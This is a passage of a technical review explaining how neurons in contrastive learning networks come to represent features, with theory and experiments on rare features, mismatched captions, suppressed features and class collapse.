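The best evidence for one output per class comes from a simpler experiment on CIFAR-10, in which any two images of the same class could form a positive pair. The dataset has ten classes, and activity concentrated in ten outputs. The outputs also varied along about ten independent directions, which would be impossible if some of the ten active outputs were copies of each other. So training can avoid duplicates even though the constraint allows them, at least when the classes are few and don't overlap.

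When images of different objects share a feature, training may work both for and against it. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026) gives the example of a blue sky behind both birds and planes. A positive pair of bird pictures pulls the sky feature's outputs together, while a bird and a plane used as negatives push them apart.

Wang and colleagues also compared their constraint with an ℓ1 penalty on CIFAR-10. About 70% of the outputs were zero with the constraint, but only 0.03% with the penalty. They counted an output as zero only if its size was below 0.00001, and an ordinary deep network can't easily hold an output that close to zero for many different images. The count doesn't show how unequal the outputs were, or how many of them shared a feature, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the argument that an ℓ1 penalty leaves one winner.

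### When a learned feature stops attracting neurons

In some supervised problems, the first neuron to learn a feature fits that feature's whole contribution to the target before the other neurons' weights have grown. This resembles deflation, a method that finds the largest component of a data set, subtracts it, and repeats this on the remainder.

In *Understanding Deflation Process in Over-parametrized Tensor Decomposition*, Ge, Ren and colleagues (2021) trained a model to represent a tensor, a table of numbers with more than two dimensions, as a sum of simple components. In one experiment, the tensor had five true components of different sizes, and the model had 50 trainable ones with tiny starting weights. Training fitted the true components roughly one at a time, starting with the largest. The loss depends on the difference between the model and the target, so a true component that the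 model already fits no longer influences the training of the remaining components.

But this doesn't guarantee a single winner. Several trainable components can grow towards the same true component, and the proof counts it as fitted when their squared lengths add up to nearly the right total. That is the same kind of shared budget as in Wen and Li's stage III. (The proof covers a slightly modified procedure, which restarts small components from time to time.)

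A sole neuron also requires the leader to be far ahead when the signal disappears. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, prove that this happens in a network trained to reproduce the outputs of another network. The target network has one neuron for each of several orthogonal directions. The squared cosine $s$ between a trained neuron and a target direction grows approximately as

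$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 8a s^2, \qquad s(t) = \frac{1}{1/s_0 - 8at}$$

where $a$ is the strength of that direction and $s_0$ is the starting value. The formula holds while $s$ is small. It stays near its starting value for a long time and then shoots up around $t = 1/(8as_0)$.

Suppose a runner-up starts with a cosine 5% below the leader's. By the time the leader's squared cosine rises sharply, the runner-up's has grown only about tenfold. If both squared cosines started near 0.001, the leader's is approaching 1 while the runner-up's is still near 0.01. The runner-up's weights are also still very short, because they lengthen only once the neuron is nearly aligned with its direction. The leader then fits the target, the signal disappears, and the runner-up stops growing. In Wen and Li's stage II, the same 5% lead typically becomes a lead of about 60%, because a neuron's growth rate in that stage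 never exceeds a fixed percentage.

A neuron that loses one direction can still capture another. Ren and colleagues match neurons to directions one pair at a time, starting with the pair that has the best combination of strength and initial cosine. They remove each matched pair before choosing the next. If one neuron is initially the best match for two directions, it takes one of them and the next-best unused neuron takes the other. Unmatched neurons stay close to zero length. In the limit, the network needs only a logarithmic factor more neurons than directions.

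That limit requires a very large number of neurons, as in Wen and Li's proof. For 100 directions and a 10% chance of failure, the conditions on the starting weights require more than 100 million neurons. Ren and colleagues also simulated a target with 1,024 directions in a 2,048-dimensional space, and the loss fell at about the predicted rate. But loss curves don't show how many neurons ended up on each direction, because two neurons sharing a direction can fit it as well as one.

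## What happens when some features are rarer, or the pairs do not match?

The network learns rare features more slowly than common ones. In a small experiment with published values for individual neurons, the rare features ended up spread thinly over many neurons, while each common feature had a few strong neurons. When pairs are mismatched, for example because captions often name the wrong feature for an image, a neuron learns the right and wrong features together, so neurons compete for pairs of features. Wen and Li's theory covers neither case, because in it all features are equally common and both views of a sample contain the same features.

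### A model with unequal frequencies

In the model of Liao and colleagues, an input is a sequence of tokens, such as patches of an image. Each token, like an input in Wen and Li's model, is a mixture of features and noise. An attention layer with one head replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. A feature has the same sign in every token that contains it, so averaging preserves the feature while some of the noise cancels. The averages go to neurons with the same two-sided threshold as before, and each neuron sums its outputs over the tokens. The attention weights start as identity matrices, and the theorems cover only the neurons' weights.

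The two members of a positive pair contain the same features with the same signs but have independent noise, so this model needs no masks. Feature $j$ appears in a token with probability of order $\epsilon_j \log\log d/d$, where $\epsilon_j$ is the feature's relative frequency, ranging from $\epsilon_{\min}$ for the rarest features to $\epsilon_{\max}$ for the most common.

### A slower start that compounds

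Training has the same three stages as in Wen and Li's proof, but each feature's growth rate in stage I is now proportional to its relative frequency $\epsilon_j$. The growth compounds, so a small difference in rate becomes a large difference in size. If we ignore weight decay, a feature half as common as another grows tenfold while the other grows a hundredfold. In the earlier example with 1,000 features and a million coordinates, the feature part of the weights has to grow about 32-fold to match the noise. In the time common features take to do this, a feature half as common grows only 5.6-fold, so it falls behind by a factor of 5.6.

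The proof by Liao and colleagues gives a smaller gap between common and rare features, because it replaces the compounded growth over all of stage I with a single linear term. Growth is then roughly proportional to frequency, so a feature half as common falls behind by a factor of 2. The later bounds depend on this factor, so they probably understate how far rare features fall behind in stage I.

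In stage II, a neuron above its threshold again grows at a rate proportional to $\epsilon_j$, but the threshold rises on the same schedule for every neuron. With 1,000 features and $C = 10$, a neuron must start about 5% above its threshold to stay ahead of it if its feature is common, and about 12% above if its feature is half as common. In the example with 25,000 neurons, about 2.2 neurons per common feature meet this requirement, compared with 0.8 per rare feature, even if stage I leaves no gap. The disadvantage for rare features comes from the hand-set schedule, and trained thresholds might not produce it.

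In stage III, the theorem puts a neuron's correlation with each of its dominant features between $\frac{\epsilon_j}{\epsilon_{\max}}\frac{\tau}{\Xi_2}$ and $\frac{\epsilon_j}{\epsilon_{\max}}\tau$. Both limits are lower for rare features, but the ranges overlap almost completely. With 25,000 neurons, 1,000 features and a frequency ratio of 2, $\Xi_2$ is about 4,400. A common feature's range runs from $\tau/4{,}400$ to $\tau$, and a rare one's from $\tau/8{,}900$ to $\tau/2$. One neuron's correlation with a rare feature could therefore be far larger than another's with a common feature.

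The theorem also puts the feature strength $F_j$ at order $(\epsilon_j/\epsilon_{\max})^2\,\tau\log^3 d$. Order bounds ignore constant factors, and a fixed frequency ratio is a constant factor, so this bound doesn't imply that a feature half as common ends up with a quarter of the strength.

The earlier balance between pull and weight decay gives a different estimate. If feature $j$ is present in a fraction $p_j$ of samples, growth stops at

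$$F_j = \tau\log\!\left(\frac{2}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{p_j}\right)$$

With 1,000 features and $C = 1$, the weakest weight decay Liao and colleagues allow gives about $11\,\tau$ for both a common feature and one that is half as common. The strongest gives about $7.0\,\tau$ for the common feature and $4.3\,\tau$ for the rarer one. If weight decay were slightly stronger than that, the rarer feature would shrink from the start. So if weight decay is weak and a rare feature has kept its neurons, it should eventually become about as strong as a common one.

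### How the thresholds for lucky neurons change

To allow for different growth rates, Liao and colleagues change both of the constants that sort neurons at initialization:

$$c_1 = 2(1+\gamma)\left(\frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{\epsilon_{\min}}\right)^2, \qquad c_2 = 2(1-\gamma)\left(\frac{\epsilon_{\min}}{\epsilon_{\max}}\right)^2$$

Here $\gamma$ is a small constant. As before, $c_1$ sets the higher threshold, for lucky neurons, and $c_2$ sets the lower one, for candidates.

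With equal frequencies and 1,000 features, both constants are about 2 and both thresholds are close to 3.7 standard deviations. At a frequency ratio of 2, the higher threshold rises to 7.4 standard deviations and the lower one falls to 1.9. The higher threshold rises because a lucky neuron must start with a larger correlation to make up for slow growth. The lower one falls because a neuron that starts with a modest correlation with a common feature can still grow fast enough to matter.

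From these definitions, they derive two bounds:

- Every feature has at least on the order of $m \cdot d^{-(\epsilon_{\max}/\epsilon_{\min})^2}$ lucky neurons.
- Every neuron has at most on the order of $d^{\,1-(\epsilon_{\min}/\epsilon_{\max})^2}$ dominant features.

With constants set to one, a frequency ratio of 2 and $d = 1{,}000$ features, the first bound is $m/d^4$, so it guarantees one lucky neuron per feature only if the number of neurons $m$ is about a trillion. The second bound allows a neuron to have about 178 dominant features. If the frequencies were equal, a thousand neurons would be enough to guarantee one lucky neuron per feature, and the second bound would allow only a constant number of dominant features per neuron.

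Liao and colleagues conclude that imbalance reduces the number of specialised neurons and makes neurons mix more features. The bounds don't prove this, because each is only an upper or a lower limit. A network with far fewer than a trillion neurons may still have many pure neurons for its rare features, and a neuron that may have up to 178 dominant features could have just one. The bounds also depend only on the most extreme frequencies in the data, so they are the same for common and rare features. At initialization, a rare feature has, on average, as many strongly correlated neurons as a common one, because random weights don't depend on the data.

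The first bound, $m/d^4$, has a more serious problem. It counts neurons that pass the higher threshold for one feature, but a lucky neuron must also stay at or below the lower threshold for every other feature. At 1.9 standard deviations, a neuron has about a 6% chance of passing the lower threshold for any one feature, so it passes for about 63 of the 1,000 features on average. The chance that it passes for none of the other 999 is about $5 \times 10^{-29}$. Even a network with a trillion neurons would almost certainly have no lucky neurons by this definition, and the problem gets worse as $d$ grows. The guarantee of pure neurons therefore fails at this frequency ratio, though training may still produce some.

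### Where the rare features went in the experiments

Liao and colleagues varied the relative frequency of the rare features from 0.1 to 1, at three noise levels, and trained 100 networks for each setting. They counted the neurons whose cosine with a rare feature exceeded 0.3. Both the average count and the highest cosine rose as the feature became more common. In similar experiments, the outputs for the two members of a positive pair also became more similar, and a linear model trained on the outputs made smaller errors.

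The count includes mixed neurons, because a cosine of 0.3 is only 0.09 when squared. For example, Neuron 10 in the network with nine features would count towards Feature 7, although it matches Feature 2 better.

In that network, Features 0 to 4 are common and Features 5 to 8 are rare. The paper names two lucky neurons each for Features 0 and 1, one each for Features 2, 3 and 4, and none for any rare feature. It presents these as examples, so the list may be incomplete. *On the Training Dynamics of Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Feature Distributions*, an earlier workshop paper (Liao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), gives the squared cosines for 13 neurons. These match the later paper's values for its named examples, so they probably come from the same run. Neuron 12, which isn't among those examples, has a squared cosine of 0.31 with Feature 4 and at most 0.07 with any other feature.

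The table summarises the printed values. The sums and effective numbers are new calculations. The effective numbers use the earlier formula, with squared cosines in place of squared correlations.

| Feature | Frequency | Best match | Sum over 13 neurons | Effective number of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Common | 0.28 | 0.96 | 5.3 |
| 1 | Common | 0.27 | 0.85 | 4.7 |
| 2 | Common | 0.25 | 1.20 | 6.4 |
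| 3 | Common | 0.22 | 0.66 | 4.3 |
| 4 | Common | 0.37 | 1.24 | 4.2 |
| 5 | Rare | 0.16 | 0.69 | 8.3 |
| 6 | Rare | 0.13 | 0.73 | 9.5 |
| 7 | Rare | 0.15 | 0.88 | 9.9 |
| 8 | Rare | 0.09 | 0.73 | 11.3 |

The rare features are still present in the weights. Their sums average about three quarters of those for the common features, and all four exceed the sum for Feature 3. But each rare feature is spread over 8 to 11 of the 13 neurons, compared with 4 to 6 for a common feature. Neuron 8 is the only neuron whose best match is a rare feature. It matches Feature 5 at 0.16, and Features 0 and 3 at 0.12 each.

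This is roughly what stage I would produce without stage II. All the features grow out of the random starting weights, but no neuron ever pulls clearly ahead on the rare ones. Other explanations could fit, since this is a single run with nine features, and cosines don't show the length of each neuron's weight vector.

Even the named lucky neurons are less pure than the theorem describes. Neuron 4 matches Feature 2 at 0.24, but its matches with the other eight features add up to 0.45.

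### Hiding the weakest neurons during training

Liao and colleagues also analyse a way to strengthen rare features without knowing which samples contain them. At every training step, the method temporarily removes, or prunes, the neurons with the smallest weights. The remaining neurons determine the similarities and therefore the shares of the line-up. The update then applies to all the neurons, including the pruned ones.

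If the smallest neurons carry rare features, hiding those neurons makes samples with the rare features harder to match. In the earlier example, the positive had similarity 2, two negatives had similarities 1 and 0, and the pull was 0.33 at $\tau = 1$. Suppose a hidden neuron had contributed 1 to the positive's similarity and nothing to the negatives'. Without it, the positive's similarity falls to 1 and the pull rises to 0.58. The hidden neuron also receives this stronger pull, so its correlation with the rare feature grows faster.

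The idea comes from *Self-Damaging Contrastive Learning*, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2021). They built on the finding that pruning can expose samples that a network has trouble memorizing, and used it to balance learning without class labels. *Damage GAN* (2023), which applies the method to image generation, describes it as training a network alongside a pruned competitor and encouraging their outputs to agree. Liao and colleagues adapt the approach to their model and give a theory for it.

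In their Theorem 3.2, pruning a fraction $\alpha$ of the neurons adds growth of order $\alpha/d$ per step along the rare feature and at most order $\alpha/d^2$ along the others. At the end, the bounds on a lucky neuron's correlation with the rare feature no longer include the frequency ratio. For simplicity, the theorem assumes that the procedure prunes only neurons aligned with a single rare feature and that all the other features have comparable strength.

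The proof also assumes that the rare feature already has a lucky neuron. Pruning then strengthens that neuron, but the proof doesn't show how a feature without one could gain one. The theorem states that at least on the order of $m/d$ neurons specialise in the rare feature after pruning, up from $m/d^4$ at a frequency ratio of 2. But the initial weights determine which neurons are lucky before pruning begins, and the detailed theorem behind this result doesn't include such a count.

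When thresholds are negligible, pruning speeds up all of a feature's pure neurons by the same percentage, hidden or not, so it should not change how the feature is divided among them either.

The practical test used image collections in which some classes have many more images than others. Liao and colleagues kept each network fixed and trained a linear classifier on its outputs. In the table, the imbalance is the number of images in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the most common fifth of the classes and the rarest fifth, in percentage points.

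| Data set | Imbalance | Accuracy without pruning | Accuracy with pruning | Gap without | Gap with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | 1 | 90.93% | 91.52% | 1.54 | 1.28 |
| CIFAR10-LT | 10 | 79.25% | 84.92% | 3.42 | 2.99 |
| CIFAR10-LT | 100 | 74.24% | 81.31% | 5.69 | 5.62 |
| CIFAR100-LT | 10 | 51.21% | 56.33% | 2.45 | 1.37 |
| CIFAR100-LT | 100 | 47.12% | 54.93% | 7.11 | 4.38 |
| ImageNet-LT | 256 | 63.21% | 65.12% | 8.47 | 7.21 |

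Pruning helped much more on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 than on the balanced one. On CIFAR100-LT, it also substantially narrowed the accuracy gap between common and rare classes, which fits the idea that rare features benefited. On CIFAR10-LT at an imbalance of 100, accuracy rose by seven points but the gap hardly changed, so common and rare classes must have gained about equally. None of these tests measured how many neurons carried a feature before and after pruning.

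### When captions name the wrong feature

Many contrastive networks learn from images paired with captions. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that this training assumes an image and its caption represent the same concept, which is often untrue in real data. In *Contrastive Learning with Data Misalignment*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyze how this mismatch affects individual neurons.

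Their model has one network for images and another for text, each with a single layer of two-sided neurons. Neuron $i$ in one network is paired with neuron $i$ in the other, because the similarity sums the products of their outputs. Feature $j$ has a direction $M_j$ in the images and a direction $H_j$ in the captions. Like InfoNCE, the loss pulls matching pairs together, but unlike InfoNCE, it penalizes the squared similarity of every non-matching pair.

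A small part of the data has accurate captions. In the rest, each feature $j$ has one fixed wrong partner $j'$. When an image contains $j$, its caption contains $j'$ instead of $j$ with probability $C_s < 1/2$. For example, the caption for a photograph of a car might give a price and leave out the make.

With thresholds at zero, a mismatched caption pulls an image neuron towards feature $j$ to the extent that its text neuron responds to $j'$. The two features therefore feed each other's growth. Suppose an image neuron and its text neuron have equal correlations with each feature, and nearly all captions come from the noisy data. From the update equations of Sun and colleagues, the sum $s$ of the neuron's correlations with $j$ and $j'$ and the difference $\delta$ between them then grow as

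$$s(t) = s_0\,e^{pt}, \qquad \delta(t) = \delta_0\,e^{(1-2C_s)pt}$$

where $p$ is the probability that an image contains the feature.

Suppose a neuron starts with a correlation of 1 with the right feature and 0 with its wrong partner, and 30% of captions name the wrong feature. By the time the sum of the two correlations has grown a hundredfold, the difference between them has grown only 6.3-fold. The correlations are then about 53 and 47, so the neuron has become an almost even mixture of the two features. They would be about 82 and 18 if 5% of captions named the wrong feature, and 100 and 0 if every caption were accurate.

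The mixing erases a neuron's preference within the pair. But the sums grow by the same percentage for every neuron, so a neuron that leans more strongly towards the pair keeps its lead over the others.

Sun and colleagues prove that after training on the raw captions, every pair of matching neurons correlates substantially with both features in some mismatched pair, with only a small remainder elsewhere. Each such pair of features has at least a constant number of these neurons. After training on repaired captions, every neuron is instead pure, and each feature has at least a constant number of pure neurons. Neither theorem shows that only one neuron captures a given feature.

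To repair the captions, they first train on all the data, then use the accurate pairs to fine-tune a model that writes captions. This model generates a new caption for each noisy image, which replaces the old caption if it matches the image better. Finally, they train again on the improved data. In the theory, this reduces the chance of a wrong feature from a constant to order $1/d$.

### Evidence from simulations and from CLIP

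Sun and colleagues tested the theory with 50 features, 80 neurons, 1,000 accurate pairs and 5,000 noisy ones, and averaged the results over 20 trials. They counted a feature as purified if at least one neuron matched it better than it matched any other feature, with a cosine above 0.5. With repaired captions, nearly all 50 features were purified even at a mismatch rate of 0.3, but the number dropped sharply at 0.35. With raw captions, the number fell much faster as mismatches increased.

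That result also limits how many features can have duplicate neurons. Each neuron can be the purified neuron for only one feature, so if 80 neurons cover all 50 features, at least 20 features have exactly one such neuron. If each neuron had settled on a random feature independently of the others, about 10 of the 50 features would have had none. The network covered nearly all of them, which suggests that the neurons influenced which features the others learned. The squared penalty could cause this by opposing further growth on features that already have strong neurons, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. Its features were also less sparse than in the theory, with about five in each image.

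For a more realistic test, Sun and colleagues used CLIP, a widely used design for learning from images and captions. They ranked the 512 neurons in a CLIP model's last layer by how similar their weights were to those of the other neurons. Keeping only the least similar neurons gave the best accuracy on new classification tasks, a random selection came second, and the most similar neurons did worst. They take low similarity as a sign of purity. But several pure neurons for the same feature would also have similar weights, so the result could reflect the harm of mixing features, the waste of duplicating them, or both.

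They also shuffled some of the captions and retrained the last layer. The more captions they shuffled, the more similar the neurons' weights became. On the Caltech-101 image collection, accuracy fell from 59.7% to 48.2% with 10% of the captions shuffled, and to 44.5% with 80% shuffled. On a collection of food photographs, it fell from 12.9% to 11.1% over the same range. Shuffling pairs an image with random wrong features, whereas the theorem is about a feature repeatedly paired with the same wrong feature. The experiment therefore shows that mismatched captions can damage a representation, but it doesn't directly test how two particular features merge in one neuron.

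LaCLIP, a version of CLIP that trains partly on captions rewritten by a language model, usually performed better than CLIP. With one collection of 12 million pairs, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 35.0% to 42.6%, but with another collection, accuracy at recognising pet breeds fell from 82.7% to 78.2%. The gains may not come entirely from captions matching their images better, because rewriting also makes captions more varied.

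## Which features end up with no neuron?

In Wen and Li's main setting, where all features are equally common and masks separate the noise in the two views, every feature gets at least one pure neuron. In other settings, a feature can end up with no neuron because easier features are enough to identify the matching pairs, because the network has too few outputs, or because the augmentation destroys the feature. In methods without negatives, every neuron may learn the same strong feature.

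### What full coverage provides

Theorem 3.4 of Wen and Li guarantees these pure neurons in a network with $m = d^{1.01}$ neurons. It also shows that each neuron has a bounded number of dominant features. The neuron's correlation with any other feature is so small that all the other features together make up a vanishing share of the squared length of its weights as $d$ grows.

To test the representation, Wen and Li freeze the network and train a linear readout, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. The label is a weighted sum of the feature values $z_j$, or the sign of that sum, and every feature has a nonzero weight. Their Corollary 3.5 shows that about $d^{1.001}$ labelled samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for the error to tend to zero as $d$ grows. Linear regression on the raw inputs could need as many as $d^{100}$ samples.

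For very large $d$, that is fewer labelled samples than neurons. That can be enough because duplicate neurons add no new signal to fit. If five pure neurons carry Feature 7, their outputs rise and fall together. When thresholds are negligible, the smallest readout weights that recover $z_7$ are $\alpha_{i7}/F_7$, and their squares sum to $1/F_7$. A single neuron with the same total strength would also need a squared weight of $1/F_7$, so duplicates don't change how hard the readout is to fit.

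The network needs far more neurons than features to give every feature a candidate neuron. In the earlier example, even 25,000 neurons leave about six of the 1,000 features without a candidate, although 1,000 neurons would be enough if each captured a different feature.

A small readout error doesn't prove that every feature has a neuron. Suppose the label gives 1,000 features equal weight and one of them has no neuron. The readout then misses only 0.1% of the label's variance, but it fails completely on a task that depends on that feature alone.

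### Missing, weak and mixed features

A feature without a pure neuron may still be present in the outputs. The invented examples below show how much of Feature 1 a linear readout can recover when Features 1 and 2 are independent and equally common, with no noise and no thresholds.

| Neurons' outputs | Feature 1 is | Share of its variance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| $10z_2$ | Missing | 0% |
| $0.1z_1$ and $10z_2$ | Weak | 100% |
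| $6z_1 + 8z_2$ | Mixed | 36% |
| $6z_1 + 8z_2$ and $-8z_1 + 6z_2$ | Mixed | 100% |

To recover the weak feature, the readout has to multiply the first output by ten, along with any noise in it. A threshold above 0.1 would silence that neuron, and the feature would be missing from the outputs even though it was still in the weights.

The single mixed neuron loses no information. Each of the nine combinations of $z_1$ and $z_2$ produces a different output, so a nonlinear readout could recover Feature 1 exactly. In *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) count a feature as suppressed if even the best linear readout of it has some error, and they likewise point out that the information may still be there.

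Most of the experiments below measure the accuracy of a linear classifier. Low accuracy shows that a feature is hard to read out, but not whether it is missing, weak or mixed. The weights that Liao and colleagues published show that their rare features were mixed.

### Without augmentation, the outputs are almost all noise

In Theorem 3.2, Wen and Li train the network without masks, so the two members of a positive pair are identical. The loss still approaches zero, but the network's output for a sample $x = Mz + \xi$ points in almost exactly the same direction as its output for the noise $\xi$ alone.

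This happens because noise identifies a sample better than its features do. An identical copy shares all of the sample's noise, which is much longer than the signal. No negative shares that noise, but some negatives contain the same features.

According to Corollary 3.3, a linear readout of this network fails on both the regression and the classification task, however many labelled samples it gets. (The printed bound has classification accuracy tending to zero, presumably a misprint for chance level, because reversing every answer would otherwise give a nearly perfect classifier.) The loss becomes small with or without masks, so a small loss is no evidence that the network has learned the features.

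*Contrast encodes inductive bias* (Gulati and Nemenman, 2026) reports a similar failure in models that learn the dynamics of physical systems. When noise stays roughly constant within each recorded trajectory, contrastive prediction encodes the noise in preference to the variables that govern the system. Training on more or longer trajectories doesn't fix this.

### When easier features already identify the pair

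If one feature is enough to give the positive example nearly all the softmax probability, the gradient for learning every other feature in that sample shrinks. Wen and Li's features avoid this problem because they occur independently, so each appears alone in some samples, and the network needs it to match them. A feature that always appears with an easier one is never needed in this way, so it can end up with no neuron.

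Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, added a random number to each image as extra channels of bits, using the same number for both views of the image. Ten random bits divide images into 1,024 groups, so in a batch of 1,024 each image shares its group with about one other. The network can then match most pairs of views from the bits alone. A few bits were enough to stop it from learning useful features of handwritten digits. Larger batches are an impractical fix because each extra bit doubles the batch size needed. The bits did much less harm to a generative model, which has to reconstruct the picture.

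Another experiment used two digits on a canvas, one of them enlarged. The table gives a linear classifier's accuracy on the other digit, which stayed 20 pixels across.

| Size of the other digit | Contrastive, $\tau = 0.05$ | Contrastive, $\tau = 0.2$ | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 97.8% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| 40 | 96.2% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| 60 | 88.5% | 24.9% | 99.1% |
| 80 | 39.9% | 20.3% | 99.0% |

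An untrained network scored about 17%, so at the higher temperature the contrastive network learned almost nothing about the small digit once the large one was 60 pixels across. The lower temperature probably helped because it makes the loss push each image mainly away from the negatives most similar to it. Those negatives tend to show the same large digit, so the network has to use the small digit to tell the images apart.

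Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove that for any feature, one network that minimizes the contrastive loss ignores the feature completely and another distinguishes all its values. The proof assumes that outputs have length one, that there are infinitely many negatives, and that each feature is spread evenly over a sphere. A network that outputs the value of one feature and ignores the rest minimizes the loss, because matching pairs get the same output and the outputs cover the sphere evenly, which is all the loss requires.

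They also trained 33 networks on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Networks with a lower loss were better at colour but worse at shape and texture. Lowering the temperature improved shape and texture but made colour worse. They also prove that if an image's positive and negatives all share some feature, the best network ignores that feature. Harder negatives can therefore make a network learn a missing feature and lose one it had already learned.

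Their remedy makes the matching task harder without changing the images. It lowers the positive's similarity by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$, raises each negative's by the same amount, and averages the resulting loss with the ordinary one. In the earlier example with similarities of 2, 1 and 0, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 raises the pull from 0.33 to 0.58 at $\tau = 1$. Features that were enough for the original task no longer are, so others keep growing. In the experiment with colour, shape and texture, the remedy improved all three at every temperature tested. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) instead trains in stages, adding new features while preserving those from earlier stages.

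More recently, Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, kept the loss the same and added a large amount of speech to the training data of a model that matches audio with text. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 89% at recognising spoken keywords but fell from 35% to 21% at recognising emotion in speech. Emotion accuracy stayed at 21% after training on another 29,428 clips whose captions named emotions or vocal sounds such as laughter. Those captions also described the scene, such as ducks or a train, so the model could tell the clips apart without using emotion.

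By contrast, 7,442 clips of actors speaking the same twelve sentences in different emotions raised emotion accuracy to 51%, while keyword accuracy fell by five points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the captions, because the two collections also contain different audio. Tonmoy then rewrote the larger collection's captions so that they differed only in emotion. With the audio unchanged, emotion accuracy rose by 8.9 points on average. So a feature must be needed to separate the negatives, not just present in the data. These scores depend on how well the audio outputs match the text outputs, so the 21% doesn't prove that emotion was missing from the audio outputs.

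### Too few outputs, or the wrong augmentation

In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) work out exactly which features a linear network drops. In their model, every sample has a class feature (such as dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), and one of many irrelevant features, such as a background. The loss has the same squared penalty as in Sun and colleagues' model of mismatched captions. Many sets of weights minimise this loss, and Xue and colleagues study the set with the smallest weights because gradient descent tends to favour simple solutions.

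If the network has too few outputs for all the features, this solution keeps the ones with the most variance. Suppose the class feature has a variance of 0.81 and the subclass feature a variance of 1. Eight backgrounds of strength 3 each appear in an eighth of the samples, so each has a variance of $9/8 = 1.125$. A network with five outputs then learns five backgrounds and neither the class nor the subclass feature. The class feature has the least variance, so the network needs at least eleven outputs to learn it, one for each of the ten features and one for the data's constant average.

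In this solution, no neuron has any correlation with a dropped feature. Another solution with the same loss keeps the class feature, so the loss alone doesn't explain why it is dropped. In simulations, the behavior of gradient descent was consistent with the smallest-weight solution, and the network lost the class feature once a competing background had more variance.

Xue and colleagues also trained deep networks on CIFAR-100 images with one random bit added. Widening the network from 4 to 128 units raised its accuracy on broad classes from 23.5% to 57.4%. Part of this gain may not come from the extra outputs, because width affects other things too.

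Extra outputs don't always help. In another theorem, there are so many possible backgrounds that each training sample has its own, and the augmentation slightly disturbs the class feature but leaves the background intact. The smallest-weight solution then doesn't represent the class feature at any number of outputs. The background has the same effect as the noise in Wen and Li's network without masks. It is identical in both views and different in every other sample, so it identifies the pair perfectly. As with the noise, the remedy is an augmentation that changes the background between views.

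### Class collapse

Labels can also leave a feature without a neuron. Supervised contrastive learning treats any two samples of the same class as a positive pair, even a fluffy dog and a smooth-haired dog. Fluffiness then no longer helps to match pairs, and the network stops distinguishing subclasses within a class, which is called class collapse.

Xue and colleagues prove that every lowest-loss solution gives the same output for all training samples of a class, but not necessarily for new ones. Because there are fewer training samples than input dimensions, the weights can change in some directions without affecting any training output. Noise in the samples tilts these directions slightly towards the subclass feature, so a solution with large weights in them can distinguish subclasses almost perfectly in new data. In the basic version of their model, where the subclass feature averages zero,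 the lowest-loss solution with the smallest weights has no correlation with that feature.

The network can learn the subclass feature and then lose it. Xue and colleagues prove that gradient descent learns it early in training if the feature's average is far enough from zero. They observed the later loss in an experiment on CIFAR-100, where they trained a network with 20 broad labels and tested it on the 100 finer classes. Accuracy on the finer classes rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy on the broad classes kept rising. They conjecture that gradient descent's bias toward simple solutions causes the decline. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) still described the exact mechanism as not fully understood.

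Combining the supervised and unsupervised losses can preserve both the class and subclass features. The supervised loss gives the class feature extra weight, so the backgrounds no longer suppress it, and the unsupervised loss still rewards the network for telling subclasses apart. Xue and colleagues prove that the smallest-weight solution of the combined loss keeps both features if the subclass feature has enough variance for the unsupervised loss alone to preserve it. The table shows their results on CIFAR-100 with a random bit added.

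| Loss | Accuracy on broad classes | Accuracy on finer classes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 61.1% | 28.1% |
| Unsupervised | 52.3% | 34.1% |
| Combined | 63.9% | 35.7% |

### Without negatives, one feature can take every neuron

Some methods use only positive pairs. Their loss doesn't require different samples to have different outputs, so a network can reach the lowest loss even if all its neurons carry the same feature. In practice, applying a small extra layer called a prediction head to one of the two views usually prevents this. *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Wen and Li, 2022) explains how.

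In this model, each sample contains either a strong feature or a weak one, with equal probability. The neurons cube their inputs, so a small advantage in size quickly becomes a large one. The network rescales each neuron's output to a fixed variance, which keeps that output from shrinking to zero. Without a prediction head, every neuron learns the strong feature, so the weak one ends up missing even though the loss is as low as it can go. A neuron could learn the weak feature if its initial correlation with the strong one were low enough, but getting such a neuron by chance takes a number of neurons at least proportional to the ratio of the two features' strengths.

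The prediction head adds a multiple of each neuron's output to the others. For a network with two neurons, the second neuron's output becomes

$$F_2 = f_2 + E_{21}f_1$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the neurons' own outputs and $E_{21}$ is a trained weight that starts at zero. The network compares the rescaled $F_2$ for one view with the rescaled $f_2$ for the other, and treats the latter as a constant. Training then goes through four phases:

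1. **Learning the strong feature.** Neuron 1 happens to start with a better correlation with the strong feature and learns it. Neuron 2 has learned little of either feature.
2. **Substitution.** The quickest way to improve the match for Neuron 2 is to increase the size of $E_{21}$, which borrows the strong feature from Neuron 1. In samples with the strong feature, the borrowed part of $F_2$ soon exceeds Neuron 2's own output.
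3. **Acceleration.** Rescaling now favours the weak feature in Neuron 2, which learns it.
4. **Convergence.** Neuron 2 no longer needs to borrow, and $E_{21}$ returns to almost zero.

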